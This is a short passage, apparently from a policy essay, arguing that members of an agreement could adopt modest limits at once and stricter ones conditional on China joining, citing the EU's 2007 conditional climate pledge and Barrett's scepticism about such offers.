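Members could combine the aims in stages, with modest limits that apply at once and stricter ones that apply only when China accepts them. The European Union tried this with climate policy in 2007. It promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other industrialised countries made the same commitment. Barrett was sceptical, because other countries had rejected similar European offers in 1992 and 1997. A conditional offer has little downside for members, but they should choose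 first-stage limits they would be willing to keep if China never joined.
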